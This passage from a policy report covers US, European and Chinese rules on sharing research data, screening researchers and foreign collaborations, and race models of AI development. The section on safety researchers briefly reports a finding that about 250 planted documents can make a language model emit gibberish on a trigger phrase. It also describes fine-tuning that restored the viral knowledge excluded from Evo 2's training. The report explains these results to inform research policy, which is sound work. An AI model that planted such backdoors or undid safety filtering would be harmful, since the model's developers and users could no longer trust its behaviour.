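Britain's Alignment Project offers both money and computing power for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round and funded 60. The US National Science Foundation could run a similar competition with a reserved share of the National AI Research Resource's computing hours and let researchers at allied institutions apply. These researchers would not need access to protected data, and the United States would get their results at the same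 time as everyone else.

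## Sharing data while keeping it from rivals

Free computing time is little use to a research team that has no data to train models on. Federal agencies and the researchers they fund hold much of the country's best scientific data. The government tells them to share it, but also to keep it from certain countries.

### The duty to share

The open-government data law, part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, requires agencies to publish their data by default, in formats that software can read. Agencies may hold data back for privacy or security, and must consider whether a dataset that is harmless alone could do harm when combined with others. That risk is hard to judge, and the White House budget office did not issue its guidance on the data law until January 2025.

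The AI Action Plan treats high-quality data as a strategic asset and warns that rivals have collected huge amounts of it. It recommends that agencies consider the datasets from a researcher's earlier projects when they judge a new proposal, which would reward sharing. For restricted federal data, it relies mostly on controlled access, proposing secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy.

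Funders also set rules on data sharing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires most applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and normally to share the data by publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) changed the format of these plans. Since 1 October 2026 grantees have also had to report their progress on sharing, according to Harvard Medical School. This should make them less likely to forget their plans.

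### The Data Security Program

The main mandate for keeping data from rivals is the Justice Department's Data Security Program. President Biden ordered it in February 2024, and the Trump administration kept it. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit requirements followed that October. The department's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025), describes the rules as "effectively export controls". They apply to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

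Most of the rules apply only to "bulk" data about Americans. The final rule, which the Department of Justice (2024) issued under Biden, sets a threshold for each type of data, counted over 12 months.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
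| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

A dataset still counts toward the threshold even if its names are removed or its files are encrypted. The rules apply to any amount of location data for listed government sites, and to any amount of data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

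An American may not sell or license bulk data to a "covered person". Covered persons include companies based in a listed country, companies at least half owned from one, those companies' employees abroad, and people who mainly live in a listed country. A Chinese citizen who lives in Ohio, or who lives in France and works for a French company, is not covered unless the department names that person individually. For most types of data, an American may hire a covered person, buy services from one or accept one as an investor if the American side meets federal security requirements and submits to audits, but any such deal that gives access to bulk genomic data is prohibited. A civil penalty can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

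### A hospital consortium's dataset

Suppose a consortium of American hospitals wants to put the records of 8,000 patients on a research platform, with genomes for 300 of them. Members pay an annual fee. One applicant lives in Singapore and works for a drug company headquartered in Shanghai.

The health records alone are under the bulk threshold of 10,000, but the 300 genomes are over the threshold of 100 for genomes. The lowest threshold applies to a mixed dataset, so the whole collection counts as bulk. The applicant lives in Singapore but is a covered person because of their employer. The fee makes the membership a commercial licence, so the consortium must refuse the application.

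The hospitals could admit the applicant if they left out the genomes and gave that person data on no more than 2,000 further patients within the year. They could also admit the applicant as an individual if he or she had moved to Boston, but a licence to the Shanghai company would still be illegal.

The rule depends on payment as much as on the recipient's identity. The Department of Justice gives the example of an American who exchanges bulk genetic data with a researcher in a listed country while they write a paper together. The rule does not apply because no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. This protects ordinary academic collaboration, but a foreign intelligence service could do better by encouraging co-authorships than by buying data. The rule also excludes data already available in open repositories. As with model weights, giving a file to one person can be illegal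 even though that person could lawfully download it if it were posted publicly. Privacy law and consent forms would usually stop a hospital from publishing its records, but not every data holder faces such constraints.

### Federally funded research and the NIH bar

The consortium's answer could change if a federal grant paid for the project. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempt transactions that researchers carry out under a federal grant or contract from the main prohibitions. A hospital with a grant for genomic research may give bulk genomic data to a laboratory in a listed country as part of that research. The exemption covers only what the grant covers, so a grant that just paid for the sequencing machines would not exempt the data transfer.

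The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* reminds its researchers that the funder's own limits still apply. In practice, the exemption leaves the decision to the funding agency, which makes sense only if the agency has a rule. NIH adopted one four days before the Data Security Program began. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the same six countries from NIH's controlled-access repositories, which give sensitive data only to approved users.

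Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that NIH also ended existing projects in those countries. The databases cover subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and one of them, a cancer statistics database, had many users in China. NIH has not published evidence that these users misused the data, so it is hard to weigh the benefit of the block against the lost research.

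The Justice Department rule considers ownership as well as location, while the NIH notice mentions only location. A Singapore laboratory owned by a Shanghai company would be a covered person under the Justice Department rule, but the NIH notice does not clearly bar it. A government should use one definition for both, so that universities need to screen each partner only once.

NIH has since tightened its own system. In September 2025 NIH (2025) set common security standards for its repositories, and on the same day it issued a policy on blood, tissue and other human samples, from which a laboratory can extract genetic data. The last of the security standards took effect in February 2026. In December 2025 NIH published for comment a draft policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including health records and images of faces, regardless of how many people the data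 cover. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or treaty called for it. Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration in November 2026.

Universities are still adapting to both rules. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reported in October, 18 months after the rules took effect, that the university would start reviewing what its researchers send to the listed countries.

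### When a model contains the data

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, so NIH paused the sharing of generative AI models trained on its controlled human genomic data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a model's parameters as a form of the data itself. Until NIH issues further guidance, approved users may share such a model only with other approved users, and must delete it when the project closes.

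This works against the White House's support for open-weight models, because a developer cannot publish the weights of a model trained on some of the government's best medical data. A pause is reasonable while nobody knows how much a given model leaks, but researchers can test for leakage, for example by checking whether a model recognises genomes from its training set more readily than similar genomes outside it. NIH could let researchers release models that pass such a test instead of treating every model as a copy of the data.

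### Using data without handing it over

Researchers often need the results of an analysis but not the underlying records. Four methods are designed to provide the results without the records, and each has failed in some setting.

In a secure enclave, approved users log in to a protected computer and can take out only results that staff have checked. The United States has a few, including NAIRR's secure track. Enclaves stop casual copying and let managers log what users do, but approvals are slow, the choice of software is limited, and checking results requires staff. Enclaves offer less protection against a vetted person who intends to steal. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor with access to American tax records, took the returns of thousands of wealthy people and avoided the tax agency's alarms by uploading the files to a private website.

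Alternatively, each hospital can keep its data and run the researcher's program on site. The program might train a model at each hospital and send back only the changes to the model, an approach called federated learning. This leaves no central copy to steal, but every hospital must store its records in the same format, and researchers cannot look at individual records to find errors. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from such changes, showing that the changes can reveal the data. Adding random noise to the changes hides individuals better but makes the model less accurate.

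Removing identifiers takes little effort and leaves the data easy to use. It protects people from a casual reader but not from someone who has other information about them. In 2008 researchers showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use only a study's average genetic frequencies to tell whether that person was in it. NIH took such averages off its public site, then restored public access to most of them in 2018 after deciding that the benefit outweighed the risk.

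Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Students and programmers can use them to learn or test code without waiting for approval. A generator that copies rare patients closely can expose them, but smoothing them away makes the data useless for studying rare diseases. Theresa Stadler and colleagues found in 2022 that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation.

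None of these methods would automatically solve the problem for the consortium's applicant. The Justice Department decides whether someone has access without regard to security measures, so a Shanghai employee who can open genomic records inside an enclave still has access to them. The legal case is stronger for a system that returns only averages, but the department should confirm that. The American Medical Informatics Association has similarly asked NIH to address enclaves and federated analysis in its draft policy.

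An enclave is the best default for health records, with synthetic data for learning the system. Britain also relies on approved users. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), from the Department of Health and Social Care, sets out expectations for how these users get access to genomic data.

### European and Chinese rules

Researchers with grants from the EU's Horizon programme must keep their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Open access is the default, but a team can restrict data for reasons such as security, privacy or commercial interest if it explains why in its data management plan. This rule can adapt to cases that no list would foresee, but it relies on researchers to recognise security risks. The EU is adding a stricter system for health records, the European Health Data Space. Researchers will apply to a public body for a permit and work with the data in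 a secure environment. Most of the system's rules on research use apply from 2029.

China's 2018 rules on scientific data also state that openness is the norm and closure the exception. But if a foreign journal asks for the data behind a state-funded paper, the authors must first hand the data to their own institution. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, the state also defines a category of "important data" that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked. An organisation must pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad, and separate rules restrict human genetic material and information.

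Officials were slow to specify which data counted as important, so many companies and universities could not tell whether they needed an assessment. In March 2024 the government relaxed the rule. Organisations no longer have to treat data as important unless an authority has told them or announced publicly that it is. Academic exchanges that include neither important nor personal data need no assessment.

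The American thresholds are the easiest of the three to apply, because a hospital can count its patients. They are also crude, because they cover 101 ordinary genomes but might not cover 99 genomes of senior officials unless someone marketed the data as theirs. A good rule would combine a numerical threshold, for certainty, with a duty to explain any restriction on smaller datasets. China's experience suggests that a government should define a restricted category before creating it.

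### Biological data that could train dangerous models

The Data Security Program protects Americans' genomes from rival states. It does little about misuse, and its definition of human biological data leaves out pathogen data embedded in human datasets. NIH's draft policy excludes research that generates only non-human data. A bird flu researcher could therefore publish which mutations help the virus spread without breaking either rule. The 2012 dispute over two such papers showed how hard it is, once an experiment is done, to decide whether to publish the results.

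AI makes this gap more serious because a model could learn general patterns from many individually harmless experiments. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a proposal by biosecurity and AI researchers in *Science*, recommends five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The great majority of biological data would stay open. Controls would increase for data that could teach a model how changes in a virus affect properties such as its spread between people, and would be tightest for the most dangerous viruses. The proposal focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw sequences that have been public for decades.

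Tests of models trained without such data have given mixed results. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2, a model of DNA. The institute had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. The model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses little better than chance, but did well on many other organisms.

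Anyone could download Evo 2, though, and James Black and colleagues trained it further on 110 viruses that infect humans. They could do this because the sequences were public. Their *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025) reports that the model improved on viruses it had not seen. It also identified coronavirus variants that escape immunity, but only weakly, scoring 0.6 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is far from designing a weapon. Still, leaving data out of a model achieves much less if an attacker can get the data and train the model on it.

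Filtering ordinary text has had similarly uneven results. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that removing text about weapons of mass destruction lowered a model's score on questions about them from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage. The more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance* brought models' scores close to guessing without damaging their other abilities.

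These results support controlling a small amount of new laboratory data, but not closing the large public databases that vaccine researchers use. The levels would work only if other countries adopted them, because a virologist elsewhere could publish equivalent results. They also need reviewers who understand virology, and those people are scarce. Funders could start by assigning a level before each award, when they already decide whether the work should be secret. Screening orders for synthetic DNA adds a barrier that does not depend on secrecy. Harvard Medical School notes that federally funded buyers will have to use compliant suppliers from July 2027.

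### What safety researchers lose and gain

Most developers, including most of those that publish weights, keep their training data private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model had already seen the answers to a safety test, trace unwanted behavior to the text that caused it, or search the data for sabotage. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase, and that the number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

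Withholding information also has safety benefits. A test stays useful longer if its questions never reach the training data, and a developer that publishes its exact filters shows attackers how to slip text past them. A developer could avoid much of the loss from secrecy by letting approved researchers search its training data in an enclave without copying it. This would keep trade secrets and dangerous passages private while letting researchers answer most questions about where a behaviour came from. A few developers go further and publish their training data. Ai2, an American non-profit, does so for its OLMo models, which lets anyone compare the data with the models' behaviour, though these models are weaker than the best commercial ones.

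Under NIH's rule on genomic models, a team that discovers how its model leaks patients' DNA must delete the model when the project closes, unless NIH renews the project. Other researchers then cannot check the finding or test a fix. NIH could keep a copy in one of its own repositories and let only approved safety researchers study it there.

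## Screening researchers and collaborations

Rules on chips and data cannot control what a researcher learns by joining a project. Governments therefore screen the people and partners involved in research they fund, a practice American agencies call research security.

An agency can judge the project, the people on it or the institutions they work for. To judge the project, reviewers who know the field have to decide whether its subject would help a rival, whoever does the work. Judging people means checking each researcher's employers, funders and contracts, which is slow and can turn into suspicion of anyone with a Chinese name. Refusing all work with named institutions is quick, because a clerk can check a list, but it treats a missile engineer and a linguist at the same university alike. American agencies began by judging people and have moved towards judging institutions, and most of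 their rules apply regardless of the project's subject.

### What a grant applicant goes through

Suppose a professor in Ohio asks the Department of War for a grant to study how to detect deception in language models. In 2024 she published a paper with a colleague at Fudan University in Shanghai. One of her doctoral students has an undergraduate degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

She first has to disclose her appointments and all her research support, foreign and domestic. President Trump ordered agencies to collect this information in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) of January 2021, and according to the AAU, six of them, including the Department of War, now use common forms for it. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, she must also certify that she is not in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Broadly, this means a scheme with a sponsor in China,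 Russia, Iran or North Korea that rewards a researcher and requires something improper in return, such as passing on unpublished data or hiding the arrangement. If she applied to NSF or NIH instead, she would also need to have completed security training within the previous year.

The Department of War then reviews the risk by checking the past five years, down from ten in 2025, for talent programmes, foreign funding, patents and ties to organisations on government lists. Because Fudan is now on one of those lists, the 2024 paper requires some mitigation, which officials decide case by case. The department tells its reviewers not to reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone, but Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, reports that the department has asked universities to explain such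 ties. The comparison calls the co-author test a real challenge, since some authors on large international papers contribute very little.

A student's degree does not count as an affiliation, because the definition leaves out undergraduates and graduate students. The government screens students through visas instead. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year.

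The professor cannot include the Fudan colleague on the new project without a waiver. Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 led to a public list of foreign institutions that the defence department considers a threat to its research. The fiscal 2025 act barred the department from funding university research in collaboration with listed institutions, and Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act continued the bar. An assistant secretary can waive it for a single grant in the interests of national security.

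The Department of War published the current list in July 2026, in *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Frontado (2026) notes in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* that adding Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong extended the restrictions beyond institutions linked to the military. The department states that it has confirmed conduct at all 130 that makes misuse of American research more likely. The list gives only names and countries, so a university cannot tell from it whether the problem lies in one laboratory or throughout the institution.

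A memorandum dated 7 January 2026 went further. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, describes a ban on research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. The department also promises a shared database of risk reviews and more annual spot checks. In March it extended its funding bar to anybody on 13 government lists, up from the four it had used to assess risk in 2025. One of the 13 is the military-companies list, which has had 188 entries since June, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026). The funding bar therefore applies to a joint project with the makers of Alibaba's Qwen models just as it does to one with a missile institute.

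### From weighing risks to banning partners

In 2024 NSF, which funds far more university computer science, announced a framework called TRUST for assessing the national-security risks of proposals, starting with quantum research. It gave up on that approach for listed institutions in a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, where it declared that mitigation is "not sufficient" for them. Senior staff on a grant would be barred from working with these institutions or their employees on the funded project, and from holding a post at one or taking its money while the grant lasts. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes a report in *Science* that the plan covers nearly all Chinese research institutions.

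NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the wider set of grant rules that contains the ban, and published a revised version on 28 October. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, welcomed NSF's decisions to tie the ban to specific named lists and to keep a protection for conferences and exchanges where scientists share information openly. The second comment period closed on 27 November, and the ban is not yet in force. The U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a House bill, would apply a similar ban to all federal research awards.

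The Department of Energy still considers the subject of the research. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*, a report on a congressional hearing, describes a matrix that helps the department's laboratories rate how sensitive an unclassified field is before they decide who gets access. NIH now gives foreign partners their own linked awards so it can see where its money goes.

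Universities have responded by cutting more foreign ties than the rules require. On 17 August the Department of War told 30 of them to review their foreign ties, and Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reports that they risked losing federal funding. By 19 October all 30 had satisfied the department. According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities of Concern* (2026), the universities took more than 80 actions to end relationships, some of them precautionary and involving organisations not on the list. The department has praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum. Universities have a strong incentive to do so, because losing a grant would hurt them far more than losing a collaboration, and nobody counts the research that stops.

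### Automated vetting

The White House strategy of August 2026 calls for automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects "where appropriate". It also calls for common reporting forms and better tracking of everyone who receives federal money indirectly. Software can check thousands of publication lists for undisclosed employers, which no office could do by hand. It would also detect when an institution is added to a screening list partway through a grant, as may have happened to many researchers when Fudan was added in July.

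The difficulty is that real problems are rare. Suppose an agency receives 40,000 proposals a year, roughly NSF's number, and 200 of them hide a serious foreign tie. Suppose also that the software finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 0.9 × 200 = 180
- False flags: 0.05 × 39,800 = 1,990

Only about 8% of the flagged proposals would have a real problem. The rates are invented, but any plausible figures give a similar result. The errors would fall mostly on people with common Chinese names, because software easily confuses them with each other. Before the agency acts, a person should therefore check each flag, and the applicant should be able to see and correct the evidence.

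### Canada and Britain

Canada screens federal research grants by subject as well as institution. Since May 2024, its research councils have refused a grant only if the project aims to advance a listed sensitive technology and a named researcher is affiliated with, or funded by, a listed organisation. The first list of organisations had 103 entries, 85 of them Chinese, all with links to military or state security bodies. Researchers who only use existing technology are unaffected.

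Britain screens people when they apply to come. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office runs, many foreign postgraduates need clearance before they can study certain subjects with military uses, and since 2021 many foreign researchers have needed it too. Nationals of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. The scheme applies however the work is funded, so it covers privately funded work that American grant rules miss. It does not cover collaboration by email. The *Guardian* reported in 2023 that officials refused 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Officials extended the scheme in those years, so the rise does not necessarily mean that more dangerous people applied.

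The table applies each system to a colleague at Beihang University in Beijing, which has close ties to the Chinese military.

| System | Joint project on AI safety | Joint project on the history of astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of War | Barred without a waiver | Barred without a waiver |
| NSF, as planned | Barred | Barred |
| Canada | Barred if the colleague is named on the grant | Allowed |
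| Britain | Colleague needs clearance to come and work there | No clearance needed |

Canada's two conditions would spare much harmless research, which is a good reason to copy them. They would make little difference to AI research, though, because Canada's list of sensitive technologies includes all of machine learning. A useful version for AI would list narrower subjects, such as military targeting or the training of the largest models.

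### The China Initiative and what researchers did next

The United States tried prosecution before agencies relied on lists. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, and ended it in February 2022 after criticism that it had created a perception of bias. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021. Of the defendants, 88% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties, and prosecutors dropped several, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

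NIH ran its own inquiries, mostly through universities and out of public view. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists involved had lost their jobs, and that 81% of the 246 identified as Asian.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, before and after the NIH inquiries began. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, more clearly in citations than in the number of papers. The drop was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The comparison controls for anything that affected all international collaboration, but it cannot separate the effect of the inquiries from that of other events that damaged relations with China in those years, including trade disputes and then the pandemic.

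*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for more. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018, so the answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. The team's publication records are stronger evidence, showing that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a faster rise after 2018. Some of the increase must come from better jobs in China and from the growing number of Chinese scientists in America, so the records do not show how many left out of fear.

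In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn and colleagues studied people earlier in their careers. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. An agency can easily overlook this loss because students who never apply do not appear in its files.

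*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that restrictions hurt China. After the Initiative began, Chinese researchers with earlier American co-authors turned to other co-authors and more basic research, and the average quality of their papers fell. The drop was largest for the most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans led. Flynn and colleagues, however, found no drop in the average productivity of researchers in China when they cited less American work. The two results are compatible if elite scientists benefit from working with Americans while most others don't need to. The Aghion study measures harm to Chinese science, not gains in American security, so it doesn't justify a ban by itself.

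### Theft through universities

None of these studies counts thefts that screening prevented, and probably no study could. The public record consists of court cases and a few official reviews, which leave out undetected thefts.

Some cases are serious. In 2023 a judge sentenced Ji Chaoqun, a former student at the Illinois Institute of Technology, to eight years in prison for acting as an agent of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same ministry, received 20 years after he used the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics as cover to invite an aircraft-engine expert from GE Aviation to give a talk. The university is now on the Section 1286 list. The GE expert worked for a company, as did Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI secrets.

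Cases of research theft from university laboratories are rarer, and several are minor. A Chinese researcher at a Harvard teaching hospital hid vials of biological material in his luggage in 2019 and was later convicted of lying about it. The chemist Charles Lieber was convicted of lying about his pay from a Chinese university, not of theft. JASON, a scientific advisory group, concluded in 2019 that the problems were real but their scale was poorly understood, and nothing published since has settled the question.

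Open collaboration is much better documented than theft. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations with links to China's defence research and industry. The committee's chairman asked the Pentagon in October 2026 to update its list of military-linked institutions, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). Joint publication is not theft, since anyone can read the paper. But the partner also learns things the paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed, and the Pentagon has good reason not to pay for that.

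### Whether to screen

The case for some screening is strong. A funder is entitled to know who else pays its researchers, and an undisclosed second employer is a problem in any country. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a trustworthy colleague in Shanghai may not be free to refuse an official. Clear lists are also easier on researchers than the China Initiative was, because a professor can check a name before signing a contract instead of being told years later that it was suspicious.

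The objection to screening is that a denial strategy needs a lead over the rival, and a large part of that lead depends on immigrants from the rival country. People who leave take years of training with them. Lieber, for example, took a post at Tsinghua University's Shenzhen campus in 2025. Screening may also achieve less than it once would have. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

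These arguments mostly concern different measures. Disclosure rules drive few people away if they are clear and honest mistakes are corrected rather than prosecuted. Criminal cases over paperwork and bans on whole universities do more damage, and there is little evidence that they protect secrets. A government could keep the disclosure forms, publish its reason for each listing, and list laboratories rather than universities where possible. It could ban collaborations with listed institutions only when the subject is also sensitive. This would need more reviewers, who would sometimes let through a project that a blanket ban would have stopped. That risk is tolerable because the projects are unclassified and the researchers intend to publish them.

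### AI researchers from abroad and joint work on safety

AI depends on immigrants more than most fields. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference. Among the top fifth working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The *New York Times* found that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

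So far, most of the established researchers have stayed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. This suggests that the China Initiative did not cause an exodus from American AI, where salaries are very high. But the sample includes only people who had already arrived, so it leaves out students who chose London or Toronto instead. University safety research pays much less than work at a company laboratory and may lose people more easily.

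Researchers at American and Chinese institutions still write AI papers together, but not many. *WIRED* counted 141 papers with authors from institutions in both countries among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, or 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, the year before. These counts cover all of AI. In safety, some of the most visible cooperation has been through joint statements, such as the one that Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed in Shanghai in July 2025. Joint statements don't need grants, so the funding bars don't affect them, but they don't produce experiments either.

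The lists already affect this small field in odd ways. The only part of Tsinghua on the Section 1286 list is its Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution on AI and national security. The bar covers only funded research, but a cautious university may avoid such talks too. The Department of War also forbids grantees to use "equipment" from a listed organisation. A downloaded Qwen model probably doesn't count as equipment, but if it did, safety studies that rely on Qwen would be hard to repeat. The department could settle this with one sentence in its next guidance.

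## Keeping safety research possible under the controls

An academic team testing whether an AI model conceals its goals may need a foreign student, a Chinese model, an American company's servers and public computing time. A different rule governs each of these. There are two opposed arguments about how far a strategy should relax those rules for safety research. One is that keeping secrets and denying technology to rivals gives a country a lead, which lets it slow down and make its systems safe. The other is that secrecy hides flaws and shuts out the people who would have found them.

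### A lead to spend on caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed both arguments in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017). If the last part of a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and that work can't start until the rest of the system is running, a developer whose nearest rival is two months behind would lose the lead by doing it, perhaps to somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower creates the same problem. Publishing algorithms and code makes the problem worse, because rivals then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. With more rivals there, it is more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards.

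Bostrom suspects that letting outsiders examine an AI system helps its safety more than its capabilities. Outsiders can improve both, so the two effects might otherwise cancel out. A developer gets constant objective feedback on what its system can do but much less on whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. A developer that thinks itself unusually careful might reject this reasoning, but Bostrom notes that most groups probably think they are unusually careful.

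Bostrom therefore treats each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. Sharing code and science probably does little harm early on, because the information would have spread anyway, but more near the end of a race. Openness about capabilities helps societies prepare but may also speed up the race.

The analysis is about how much developers should publish and does not cover a government that denies technology to named rivals. It also shows only that a lead makes caution possible. A government that wants its lead for "dominance" may use it to build more capability instead.

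In April 2026 Anthropic used its lead over rivals to help 50 organisations repair their own systems. It gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit flaws in widely used software, but withheld the model from the public. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The lead had lasted about a month, and no export control on China could have extended it, because the rival that caught up was American.

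### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the lead-time argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, always wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

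A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 it values a rival's success no more than a disaster. The calculation assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the winner cuts precautions whenever a rival is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, capped at 1, so a lead of 0.3 at an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows just its own capability, only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

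| Enmity | Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, more information increases the danger. The last row describes a race in which cutting corners matters much more than skill. Two moderately hostile teams in that race are safer if they know about each other than if each knows only about itself, though complete ignorance is still safest. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing enmity always lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that would reduce enmity.

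The assumption that the best score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is:

P = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

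In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners, while two states that learn they are level have a strong reason to. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so the first effect is stronger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed it, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest and credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, so they sped up. These cases do not test the model, since someone looking for counterexamples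 could probably find some.

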